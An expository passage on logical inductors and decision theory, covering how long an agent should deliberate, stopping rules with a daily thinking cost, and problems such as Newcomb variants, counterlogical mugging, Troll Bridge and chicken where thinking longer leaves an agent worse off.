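A commenter in the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributed the mistake to a missing base case. Each agent shows that it can leave the job to a later one, but none shows that the postponing ever ends. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in an ordering under which every chain of postponements must end, some agent presses the button. The commenter wasn't sure that the paradox indicates a problem that needs solving.

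The problem matters partly because a person can see at once, even in the infinite case, that somebody has to press the button. A reasoning method that misses this hasn't captured how people think about delay. The worry is much smaller for a real agent with a deadline. It will act by the last day, though it may use up all the days before that if it loses nothing by thinking longer.

### What an inductor learns about endless waiting

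A logical inductor can form expectations without proof, so it can come to doubt that a long wait will ever end. Theorem 4.10.3 of *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.), "Learning not to Anticipate Halting", applies to any program that never halts and any computable function f, however fast it grows. The inductor's price on day n for "the program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 as n grows, even if the axioms can't prove that the program never halts.

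Each of these claims is false, and running the program for f(n) steps would show it. A fast algorithm can write the claims down, so by provability induction the prices of their negations approach 1 long before the inductor could run the program for that many steps. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to putting a program in the "don't hold your breath" category.

For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, meaning an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Suppose also that the conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it. The price of "the search succeeds within 2^n steps" will tend to 0, but the price of "the search succeeds someday" won't. This follows from another theorem, Non-Dogmatism, which says that if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Here, the axioms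 can't rule out a counterexample that is a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary number.

We can apply this to a decision, although the paper doesn't. Suppose the agent can bet on whether the search ever succeeds, on the same terms as the bet on π, and the price of success has settled near 0.2. A bet against success is worth 0.56. Waiting for the search to finish would be worth more than that if it were likely to finish soon, but the price of its finishing by any computable date tends to 0. The value of waiting therefore shrinks, and the agent does best to bet now, using its current price.

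The same reasoning covers any single question, including one that the axioms decide. The price of every sentence converges, so for a fixed sentence, the claim "the price on day f(n) differs from the price on day n by more than 0.01" is false from some day onward. Such a claim can be checked by running the inductor, so provability induction applies again and the claim's price tends to 0. The longer the agent thinks about one question, the less it expects to gain by thinking until day f(n). If it stops once the expected gain falls below a fixed tolerance, it will stop eventually. But it can't be sure that it hasn't stopped too soon, because no program can compute how long prices take to converge.

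The agent is a program too, so theorem 4.10.3 also applies to its delays. Suppose it keeps waiting only while the price of "the agent acts by day f(n)" is at least 0.5. If it waited forever, this price would tend to 0 and eventually fall below 0.5, and the agent would then act. So the agent must act on some day.

The inductor's defense against procrastination works only if the agent's reason for waiting includes a computable date. Suppose instead that the agent waits as long as the price of "the agent acts someday" is at least 0.5. If it never acts, and the axioms can't prove that it never acts, the price settles strictly between 0 and 1. The theorems allow it to settle at 0.9, in which case the agent can keep waiting forever while still expecting to act.

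### Charging for each day

The cases so far had no cost of delay. Suppose now that each day of thinking costs c, in the same units as the payoffs, and otherwise leaves the payoffs unchanged. Let M_n be the highest expected utility of any action at day-n prices. Let V_n be the value of still having the decision to make on day n:

V_n = max(M_n, E_n(V_{n+1}) − c)

The agent acts on day n if M_n is at least E_n(V_{n+1}) − c, meaning that its best action is worth at least as much today as it expects the decision to be worth tomorrow, minus the penalty for waiting. This is the standard stopping rule for such problems, with the inductor's expectations in place of ordinary ones.

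The formula defines each day's value in terms of the next day's. To compute these values, we can choose a last day, T, by which the agent must act. Then V_T = M_T, and we can work backwards to get the earlier values one at a time.

If there is no last day and thinking has no cost, the formula has solutions that make no sense. For example, V_n = 1 on every day satisfies it even if no action is ever worth more than 0. Each day's value is justified by the next day's, as in the procrastination paradox. Even a small daily cost c rules this out, as a deadline would, because a value that rests only on the next day's value then has to increase by c each day. If c is 0.01 and the value starts at 0.5, it reaches 1 after 50 days and can't keep increasing, since no action is worth more than 1. A small daily chance of losing the offer has a similar effect. For example, a 1% chance of losing a payoff of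 about 1 lowers the expected payoff by about 0.01 a day.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove a general version of this limit in *Selecting Computations*. Their agent chooses among several actions of unknown utility. Before choosing, it can perform computations that give evidence about those utilities, each of which lowers its final utility by c. The value of perfect information is how much the agent would expect to gain from learning every action's utility right now. The expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c.

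If the price of "even" is 0.5, for example, learning the digit immediately would be worth 1 more than passing. If each computation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, the best policy would perform at most 10 computations on average. Any policy with an infinite expected number of computations has a value of minus infinity, so the best policy stops with probability 1.

### How a market prices its own future value

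To use the stopping rule on day n, the agent needs E_n(V_{n+1}), the expected value of a number that depends on tomorrow's prices. V_{n+1} is a logically uncertain variable, as is B, the value of the best action at later prices. The inductor can therefore price claims such as "V_{n+1} is greater than 0.6" today, and the agent doesn't have to simulate tomorrow's market.

V_{n+1} depends on E_{n+1}(V_{n+2}), the expectation of V_{n+2} under tomorrow's prices, and so on up to the last day, T. A single short program can define all of these values if its description includes T. A designer could fix T in advance, for example based on the length of the question.

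The earlier derivation for a single postponement should extend to several under two conditions. First, the number of days between now and T must stay fixed, because each day adds a small error and the total error has to vanish. Second, when acting and waiting are nearly tied, the agent must split its stake between them instead of switching abruptly. Both conditions are inferences from the published theorems on self-trust.

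### The bet on π with a daily cost

Suppose the price of "even" is 0.5 today and will move to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, after one day of thinking. It will then stay there until the inductor learns the digit, four days from today. Today's prices already reflect this schedule. The table works backwards from day 4. Its values are in the original units, where a correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet loses 1.2 and passing pays 0, and they subtract only the costs still to come.

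| Day | Acting is worth | Value at a cost of 0.1 a day | Value at a cost of 0.2 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 (wait) | 0.36 (wait) |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 (wait) | 0.56 (act) |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 (wait) | 0.60 (wait) |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.90 (wait) | 0.80 (wait) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 (act) | 1 (act) |

If each day of thinking costs 0.1, the agent does best to wait all four days. It wins 1 and pays 0.4, for a total of 0.60. If each day costs 0.2, it does best to think for one day and take a bet worth 0.56, for a total of 0.36. The second and third days don't improve the bet, so on day 1 the agent has to decide whether to pay for three more days to raise the bet's value by 0.44. This is worthwhile if a day costs less than about 0.147.

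If an agent facing the higher cost somehow reached day 2, it should keep thinking. It has only two more days to pay for, and what it has already spent shouldn't affect the choice.

A simpler agent might look only one day ahead. On day 0, acting now is worth 0 and acting tomorrow is worth 0.56 − c, so it waits. On day 1, it bets, because tomorrow's price will be the same as today's and waiting would cost c and gain nothing. At a cost of 0.1, this agent gets 0.46, which is 0.14 less than an agent that looks all the way ahead. At a cost of 0.2, both agents stop after one day and get 0.36.

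Hay and colleagues prove that a policy that looks only one step ahead never computes when the best policy would stop. It often stops too early, though, because changing the agent's mind about what to do may take more than one computation.

They also show that if the short-sighted policy would stop now and in every state the agent could reach by continuing, then the best policy stops too. The bet at a cost of 0.1 fails this test on day 1, because an agent that reached day 3 and looked one day ahead would see a gain of 0.44 for a cost of 0.1 and would continue.

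Problems in which each computation matters less than the one before pass the test more easily. *Selecting Computations* gives the example of a choice between an option with a known chance of success, λ, and an option whose chance could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, and each simulation costs c. After n simulations, the gain from one more is at most λ(1−λ)/(n+3). This bound shrinks as n grows, so once it falls below c it stays there, and the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c = 0.01.

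Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the known option succeeds half the time, and the uncertain one succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. If each simulation reduces the final payoff by a small enough amount, the best policy keeps simulating whenever successes and failures differ by at most one. The difference can stay that small for any number of simulations, so the best policy can run for any length of time, though very long runs are very unlikely. The total reduction can exceed what the decision was worth.

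### Can the agent rely on the forecast?

If E_n(V_{n+1}) is too high, the agent thinks for too long, and if it is too low, the agent stops too early. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem that limits such errors over a series of decisions (4.8.16, Expectation Unbiasedness From Feedback). It extends the earlier result about prices to expectations. If a program can compute each true value before the inductor makes its next estimate, the average gap between the estimates and the true values tends to 0.

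The theorem also applies to any infinite selection of decisions from the series that depends continuously on the market's prices, such as those where the inductor's estimate of the value of waiting is above about 0.6. In the long run, the average value of waiting in those cases matches the average estimate, so forecasts that are too high in a recognizable way can't keep making the agent wait.

But this result is about averages. If the inductor overestimates the value of waiting by 0.3 in half of the decisions and underestimates it by 0.3 in the other half, the average error is 0, but the agent may still wait when it should act and act when it should wait. If a fast program could use the prices to tell the two groups apart, the theorem would apply to each group separately, and the errors would shrink. Otherwise, the errors can continue. The theorem also doesn't bound the error in any one decision.

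The feedback condition is especially demanding here because the quantity in question is the market's own future value. Checking an estimate of V_{n+1} means running the market through day n+1. Suppose that day n takes about 2^n steps, which is probably too generous to the algorithm. The agent could check an estimate it made on day 10 after a few thousand steps. To satisfy the condition, the next estimate would have to wait until a day numbered in the thousands, and the one after that until a day whose number has hundreds of digits or more. (The theorem as printed omits the requirement that the averaged estimates fall on such widely spaced days, but the matching theorem about prices includes it, and the expectation version presumably needs it too.)

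For an agent that makes a decision every day, the paper guarantees only the weaker result that the average gap repeatedly comes back close to 0. In practice, the inductor could probably learn a lot from partial feedback, though the theorems don't cover this. For example, the payoff of a bet on a digit of π is much easier to compute than the market's prices.

### Older theories of how long to think

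Economists and AI researchers have studied this problem for decades under names such as metareasoning. Hay and colleagues trace the idea of choosing computations by their expected benefit to Matheson in 1968. They note that I. J. Good, whose theorem about free evidence came up earlier, independently proposed using the same idea to control search in chess that year. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that optimally decide how much to deliberate before they act.

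In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a formal theory and applied it to game-playing programs for Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the utility lost to all the computing involved. When no computation has positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best. The stopping rule above is the special case where the only available computation is running the inductor for another day.

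The main difference is where the forecasts come from. In Hay and colleagues' model, the designer supplies a joint probability distribution over the results of every possible computation and the utility of every action. This works well if the computations are random simulations, since each one resembles a coin toss with an unknown bias. Computing a single digit of π doesn't come with such a distribution. An inductor can learn from many other computations how far its prices tend to move, but those prices obey the laws of probability only approximately. So the results about when the short-sighted rule is safe should hold only approximately for an inductor, and nobody seems to have proved even the approximate versions.

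Hay and colleagues also distinguish thinking from the trial-and-error problems that statisticians call bandit problems. In a bandit problem, every trial is a real action with real consequences. When an agent is thinking, it only simulates actions, and simulating a bad action usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Algorithms designed for bandit problems therefore spend too little time simulating options that currently look bad. They also have no stopping rule, because they are designed for trials that go on forever. The auction that tests hypotheses over many rounds is closer to a bandit problem. It can learn whether "think first" is a good policy, but the agent still needs a stopping rule once it is thinking about a particular bet.

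Economists usually start from a problem Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, in which someone gathers information at a constant cost before making an irreversible choice. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) gives the example of a theorist trying to prove a theorem. If a proof exists, the theorist finds it at some rate, and the longer the search goes without success, the more the theorist doubts that there is one. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer acts at once if its probability that a proof exists is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and keeps searching in between.

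We can calculate the lower threshold from the terms of the bet on π. Suppose a proof, if one exists, turns up at a rate of 10% a day, and a day of searching costs 0.02. Let p be the probability that a proof exists. An agent about to bet that there is no proof could search for one more day. With probability of about 0.1 × p, it would find a proof and win 1 instead of losing 1.2. So it should stop searching when the expected gain from another day, 0.1 × p × 2.2, falls to 0.02, at p = 1/11. Starting from even odds, this takes about 23 days of searching without finding a proof.

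Auster and colleagues then consider an agent that is unsure what probability to use, so it judges each plan by the worst case over a range of probabilities. At first the worst case is that no proof exists and the search is a waste, but later it is that a proof exists and the agent is about to give up too soon. So the agent plans to stop on a certain day, but when the day comes, it wants to continue. An agent that foresees this may stop at a random time, well before an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would, to keep its later self from searching for too long.

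An LIDT agent has a single price for each sentence, and the self-trust theorems imply that it eventually expects its later estimates to match its present ones on average. This should protect it from such predictable reversals. A designer who tried to make the agent more cautious, for example by running several inductors and using the worst estimate, could bring the problem back.

The penalty for thinking can also depend on how much the agent learns. In *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024), the agent learns about the value of its actions from experience, which covers only actions it has taken, and from reasoning, which can cover actions it has never taken. It chooses how much to reason, and its penalty is proportional to how much the reasoning reduces its uncertainty. By contrast, an agent running an inductor uses the whole day's computation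 even if it learns nothing about its decision.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study games in which players choose programs, and a player's utility depends on both the outcome and how much computation its program uses. A program with a good stopping rule is then one of the programs a player could choose. This describes the designer's position quite well, but the designer still has to find the best program.

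Working out whether to think takes thought, so the agent should first decide whether that thought is worthwhile, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman formalized this regress in 1991. An inductor offers a practical way out, though the connection is an inference. In the same day's computation, it prices "the digit is even", claims about what thinking will be worth, and claims about how good those forecasts are. The agent can then read a few more prices instead of deliberating separately at each level.

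### Choosing what to think about

In Russell and Wefald's theory, the agent compares many possible computations and chooses the most useful one. An LIDT agent with a stopping rule can choose how long to run the inductor but not which question the inductor works on.

An example from Hay and colleagues shows why the choice of question matters. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option C has a known value. The agent can learn A's exact value by giving up 0.2, and B's by giving up another 0.2.

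If C is worth 0, the agent should investigate A. It would otherwise pick B, which is worth 1 on average, so finding out that A is worth 1.5 would let it gain 0.5. This happens half the time, so the information is worth 0.25. Learning about B would be worth nothing, because even at 0.25 B beats both C and the average value of A. If C is worth 1, the agent should investigate B instead, because it can take C if B turns out to be worth 0.25 and take B if it turns out to be worth 1.75. Learning about B is now worth 0.375, while learning about A is still worth 0.25. So the best question to think about can depend on the value of an option that the agent already knows.

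The inductor does not account for this, so the obvious remedy is to have a separate program choose what to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an algorithm with limited resources that uses a partly trained inductor to predict which mathematical facts are likely to be related to its question, and directs its computing accordingly. Occasionally it would train the inductor further, when it judged that to be the best use of its resources. They call these ideas purely speculative and say that significant work remains.

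The stopping rule extends to this case if the agent compares acting now with each program it could run next, not just with running the inductor for another day. It uses the inductor's prices to forecast the value of the decision after each program. Suppose a specialized program could compute the digit of π in two days, while the inductor would need four. If each day of delay reduces the payoff by 0.1, running the program leaves the agent with 0.80, compared with 0.60 from running the inductor. The agent would need good prices on claims about how long the program takes and whether its output is correct. An inductor can learn these prices from the program's record on other digits.

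## When does thinking longer leave the agent worse off?

A fixed penalty for each day of thinking is easy to include in a stopping rule because it doesn't depend on what the agent works out that day. Thinking can also lower an action's utility, either because the agent computed some fact before choosing or because somebody predicted that the agent would compute it.

The last step of the argument for waiting relied on independent payoffs to treat a delayed action as worth the same as an immediate one. In each of the following problems the two payoffs differ, and that step fails. (This diagnosis is an inference. The people who devised the problems wanted to test decision theories, and they don't discuss the argument for waiting.)

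### A predictor the agent can outthink

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually has far more computing power than the agent. In Gary Drescher's variant, Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more and can work out the prediction. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sets up this variant with logical inductors. The predictor runs an inductor up to some day and could, for example, fill the opaque box if the price of "the agent one-boxes" is at least 0.95 on that day. The agent can run the same inductor for longer.

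If the agent acts well before the predictor's day, the predictor can simulate the agent's whole decision, including any exploration. Over a series of such problems, agents get $1,000,000 when they one-box and $1,000 when they take both boxes, so the conditional prices come to favor one-boxing.

Now suppose the agent waits until it can compute the predictor's price. It then knows whether the opaque box is full, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in either case, so it takes both. The predictor can't simulate this longer computation, but it can learn from earlier rounds that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

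One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 to the early agent and nothing to the late one, who does best to take the $1,000. Waiting and then taking the $1,000 is still better than waiting and then one-boxing, as the derivation implies, but it is $999,000 worse than one-boxing early. An agent with good forecasts would predict that its best action will look worth $1,000 later, compared with $1,000,000 now, so under the stopping rule it would act now. This requires that the inductor has learned how delay affects the box and that the agent can choose while it is still early.

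*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes Vladimir Slepnev's version, which uses proofs instead of prices. The agent looks for a proof from the axioms of Peano arithmetic that one of its choices earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and makes the first choice for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. It uses the standard axioms of set theory, which prove more than Peano arithmetic does, but it considers only proofs up to a certain length.

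The agent can therefore replay the predictor's whole search. If the predictor filled the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. If the predictor left it empty, the agent proves that taking both earns $1,000 and finds nothing better. The agent takes both in either case. Set theory has a short proof that it does, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

If the agent and the predictor swap axioms and search limits, the agent can no longer replay the predictor's search, but it can prove that it will one-box exactly when the predictor predicts that. It can then prove that one-boxing earns $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. A commenter pointed out that the losing agent's axioms, before the swap, don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it was right to take both boxes.

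### Paying for a digit that came out the other way

Suppose an extremely reliable predictor, usually called Omega, picks a remote digit of π without regard to its parity. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for 10. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent 100, but only if the agent would have handed over 10 had the digit been even. This problem, now often called counterlogical mugging, comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which uses larger sums.

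Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, paying costs 10 and gains nothing, so an agent that acts on its current prices refuses. Omega foresees the refusal, so the agent also gets nothing when the digit is odd.

An agent that thinks until it knows the digit therefore ends up with 0. If it then paid anyway, when Omega hadn't expected it to, it would lose 10 half the time, for an average of −5. The argument for waiting is right that 0 is better than −5. But its last step would replace the −5 with 45, which the agent can get only if Omega can count on it to pay regardless of what it later learns.

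The figure of 45 depends on how Omega chose the digit. One commenter objected that Omega could have looked up the digits beforehand and picked only even ones, collecting 10 every time. Nesov answered that in his version Omega isn't trying to win, and its decision to play doesn't depend on the digit's parity.

A harder objection is that an odd digit can't be even, so it's unclear what Omega is predicting. Nesov imagines Omega editing the agent's program by finding where it computes the parity, replacing the result with "even", and running the rest. A commenter replied that the question has no objective answer because the result depends on how Omega does this, and asked what an agent would do if 1 were even. Nesov thought that edit would be much harder, because knowledge of a remote digit is stored in one place in a program, while knowledge that 1 is odd affects nearly everything.

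In the discussion *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, another commenter argued that the problem makes sense only if the agent doesn't check the digit, because Omega can then tell it "even". If the agent does check, it would find that the digit is odd, and there is no fact about what it would have done after verifying a falsehood. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises a more general form of this doubt, about whether a satisfactory way of reasoning from contradictory suppositions exists.

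One participant in the discussion of Nesov's post argued that the agent should pay because of the surgery. An agent whose program returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or whether it is the altered copy that Omega is running, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit.

Even people who would pay have trouble saying when to stop paying. An agent is updateless about a fact if it makes the choice it would have judged best before learning that fact. If an agent should be updateless about digits of π, consistency seems to require it to keep its original probabilities forever. It would then go on paying even when the answer was as obvious to it as 2+2=4. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* treats this as a consequence to avoid if possible.

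### Why the agent would bind itself early

The second of Garrabrant's two obstacles for LIDT, after the 5-and-10 problem, involves a fact that the agent knows and a predictor doesn't. In each round, a random bit b is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The axioms don't settle it, but the agent's deductive process releases it in time for the decision. The predictor has a far more powerful inductor, Q, which receives the bits much later but can accurately predict what the agent would do given either value of b.

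The agent again outputs A = 5 or A = 10, and its utility is

U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 given b = 0)) / 1000

So when b is 1, the agent earns a large reward if the predictor thinks it would have output 5 had b been 0. If the predictor is exactly right, Q is 1 for an agent that outputs 5 when b is 0, and otherwise 0. The agent has four possible rules:

| Rule | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
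|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always output 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Output 5 only if b = 0 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Output 5 only if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The third rule is the best, but an agent that looks at b and then maximizes expected utility follows the first. When b is 0, the reward term is zero, and outputting 10 earns twice as much as outputting 5. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done in the other case, which its present output doesn't affect, so it outputs 10 again. It gets 0.010 on average, less than a fifth of what the third rule would have earned.

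Suppose the agent has not yet learned b. If it commits to the third rule now, in a way that shows up in the predictor's calculation, the rule is worth 0.0575. If it waits, and the predictor expects it to output 10 whatever b is, then even switching to the third rule after learning b is worth only 0.0075. The last step of the argument for waiting relies on these two values being equal.

An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 0.0475 to bind itself. It could rewrite its own program, or hand the decision to a simple program that has no access to b and always outputs 5, which averages 0.055. The binding has to hold even when the agent later wants to undo it, as it will in rounds where b is 0, because it then knows that outputting 5 loses 0.005 and gains nothing.

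Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability because the agent would prefer to follow a different decision theory from its own. He considers this an especially bad sign for anyone who wants to understand what such an agent will do, because the agent may replace the theory they studied. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, and studies several updateless decision theories for this purpose.

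Garrabrant thinks this situation comes up all the time, though the formula looks contrived. His examples are keeping secrets and playing poker. Suppose a lawyer answers "no" when asked about a merger she knows nothing about, and "no comment" when she knows of one. Her "no comment" then reveals the merger. She would do better to say "no comment" every time, though it makes her look evasive on the many occasions when she has nothing to hide. On each of those occasions, taken alone, "no" is the better answer.

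An ordinary Bayesian agent could fix this by choosing a rule using the probabilities it had before learning b. An inductor doesn't have such a starting point, because its earliest prices may be nearly useless. *Embedded Agency* lists combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty among the main open problems in decision theory.

### The agent that proves it shouldn't cross the bridge

In the problems so far, the agent loses because the predictor responds to its reasoning. In Troll Bridge, the agent's own reasoning also leads it to reject a good action. Eisenstat found the underlying results, first as a counterexample to a conjecture by Garrabrant about false suppositions. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version without the bridge, and Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents the results as a story.

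An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll under the bridge blows it up, which is worth −10.

The simplest probabilistic agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and it stays if they tie. The first two rules prevent the agent from being sure of its own action, much like exploration rules that force it to try things. The troll counts crossing as dumb when the agent crosses because of the first rule. The agent gives probability 1 to anything it has proved.

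The proof uses the full form of Löb's theorem: a system of axioms that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. Here S is the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Since S is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can't be crossing for the expected utility.
3. It must therefore be crossing because of the first clause. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
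4. So if S is provable, S is true. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the programs of the agent and the troll, so the agent's own axioms prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent now believes S with certainty and stays put. S is then vacuously true, because the agent never crosses. The size of the loss makes no difference. If the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, the agent would still give up the 10, because it is certain the explosion would follow if it crossed.

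Demski reports that the same thing happens to an LIDT agent that explores with a small probability ε, when the troll blows up the bridge on exploratory crossings. Over a series of bridges, the agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. With ε = 0.01, its average utility falls from about 9.9 to about −0.1. It then crosses only when it explores, about one day in a hundred, and the troll blows up the bridge each time. These explosions support the low estimate, and a trader who bets on a safe crossing loses money.

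An agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning can avoid this. If it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses and is right every time, while the agent that thinks about proofs learns to refuse.

The last step of the argument for waiting fails here as well, because the early agent's crossing is worth 10 and the late agent's is worth −10. The assumption that the agent's choice carries no information about the payoffs also fails, because crossing is evidence of the agent's reason for crossing, and the troll responds to that reason.

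### Disputes over Troll Bridge

Demski thinks it makes sense for an agent that acts only on proofs not to cross the bridge, since no such agent can prove that its own axioms are consistent. One commenter also defended the agent's reasoning. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and with it its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that the bridge will blow up.

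Demski's complaint is mainly about the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk. He compares it to a chess player considering a queen sacrifice that leads to mate in four. The player reasons that only weak players endanger their queens, that a weak player would bungle the next moves, and that the sacrifice will therefore fail. In the discussion, he conceded that a dumb-looking move can be evidence of dumb moves to come, but he still objected to counting a move as dumb only because of the dumb moves that would follow it.

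Other commenters objected to the proof. One noted that it depends on arbitrary details, such as what the agent does when it finds no good option. Demski responded by changing the troll to match the agent. Another argued that an agent with limited time might never find the proof, and that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a search that can prove only finitely many things. Demski replied that Andrew Critch's bounded version of the theorem can cover such searches under additional assumptions.

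The version for inductors is less well established. *Troll Bridge* omits its proof, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* has a sketch that Demski says he hasn't checked in detail. The sketch holds only once n is large enough for the inductor's conditional prices to closely reflect the proof. Suppose a trader starts with 90% of the money and bets that crossing is safe. This trader makes money as long as the agent keeps crossing, so it isn't obvious what would end its influence on prices. If the sketch is right, something must end it, but neither post works through this case.

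As a remedy, one commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking. It might reason that it is generally sensible, expect the crossing to go well, and cross before it finds a reason to expect worse. Demski asked what reasoning would tell the agent to stop there. The proof is short, so the agent may have found it before considering whether to stop. An agent that stops much earlier has to rely on its first thoughts, which he expects to be bad. If it wrongly decides that some line of thought is harmful, it has no way to discover the mistake.

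The same commenter proposed letting the agent restore an earlier state of belief after a harmful discovery. Demski objected with a case in which Omega rewards one particular action and punishes every other, but only if the agent learns of this scheme. An agent that learns of it and then erases that knowledge no longer knows which action to take, and Omega still punishes it.

Demski later came to prefer a different solution. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes giving up the rule that an agent's expectations about its actions must respect its proofs, to let the agent cross. The agent could then keep a high estimate for crossing even with a proof that crossing implies disaster, so step 2 fails. It could learn that estimate from the many times it crossed safely.

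### Deciding first

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and gets −1, while the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

Suppose your opponent is a short program that always goes straight, and you have enough computing power to simulate it. You find that going straight gets you −10 and swerving gets you −1, so you swerve, and thinking longer only makes you more certain. You would have got 1 if you had settled on going straight, by reasoning simple enough for your opponent to follow, and your opponent had been the one who thought longer. Going straight is worth 1 to the driver who settles on it first but −10 to a driver who tries it after the other has settled on it, so the last step of the argument for waiting fails again.

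Thinking longer can also hurt an agent in bargaining. Suppose two agents each name a share of $10. If the total is at most $10, each gets the share it named, and otherwise both get nothing. One agent is a simple program that always names $9. An opponent that can predict this does best to name $1, while one that couldn't predict it might have named $5. The program gains from being easy to predict and unable to adjust.

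Deciding first is risky, though, because the drivers crash if both commit early to going straight. An early commitment works only if the other agent is still thinking and can see it, so the value of waiting depends on how long the other agent will think. An agent that commits early must also rely on poor prices, which may be inaccurate about how long that will be.

### Are such problems unfair, or too rare to matter?

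You could dismiss all this by saying that no theory of choice should have to handle problems that are unfair to it. The Alignment Forum's *Fair problem class* defines a problem as fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. An offer of $10 for choosing X is fair, but it would be unfair if the $10 went only to agents that chose X because of its place in the alphabet.

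Troll Bridge looks unfair by this standard, since crossing is worth 10 or −10 depending on the agent's reason for crossing. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong raises a similar doubt about the weaker predictor. That predictor can predict only agents whose algorithms are below some level of complexity, so the algorithm seems to matter as well as the choice.

One reply is to consider a long sequence of these problems with a logical inductor as the predictor. The inductor learns from past behavior, so it eventually learns an agent's stable policy, whatever the agent's source code looks like. The payoff then depends only on the policy, which makes the problem fair. This seems right for the long run, but it doesn't help in a single round, where the predictor has no record to learn from.

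On another view, the late agent makes no mistake. Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees the money before it chooses. He holds that taking both boxes is rational, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. An agent that has computed the predictor's prediction is in nearly the same position. But Schwarz is discussing the choice an agent makes once it knows what is in the boxes. Someone who agrees with him can still think the agent would have done better to choose before it knew.

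Demski doesn't claim that problems like Troll Bridge are common. His realistic version involves alien superintelligences trolling a human-built AI, which he says isn't high on his list of concerns. He values such examples because they are simple enough to show what a theory does. There is a better case for taking the other problems seriously, because bargaining, bluffing and keeping secrets are ordinary activities, and another commenter in the fairness discussion believed that Drescher distilled his problem from a bargaining game. Leong answered that interacting with other agents is sometimes unfair, and that in some games being too rational gives the others a reason to eliminate you.

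None of this matters for the bet on a digit of π, as long as the bookmaker's terms don't depend on how the agent thinks. So the agent might first work out what kind of problem it faces and then decide how long to think. One participant in the fairness discussion argued from this idea that a single theory should be able to handle both kinds of problem by choosing the right method for each. But identifying the problem also takes thinking, and if the agent does it by running the inductor for longer, it may compute the prediction or find the proof before it learns that it should have stopped.

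## Can an early state decide how much later thinking to use?

An agent may find out that a fact is harmful to know only after working it out. One way around this is for the agent to choose a rule early, while it still knows little, and let that rule determine what it does with everything it works out later. It can then think for as long as it likes. Demski proposed a version of this for logical inductors in 2017, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

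### Choosing a program on day f(n)

The agent first runs its inductor to an early day, f(n). (This f points backwards from day n, whereas a deferral function points forwards.) The agent has a list of programs, each of which takes a set of prices and returns an action. It uses the early prices to work out an expected utility for each program r:

E_f(n)(U_n | the agent follows r)

On day f(n), the agent picks the program with the highest value. It then runs the inductor until day n, gives the program the day-n prices, and takes the action the program outputs. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent that thinks until day 1,048,576 picks its program on day 20.

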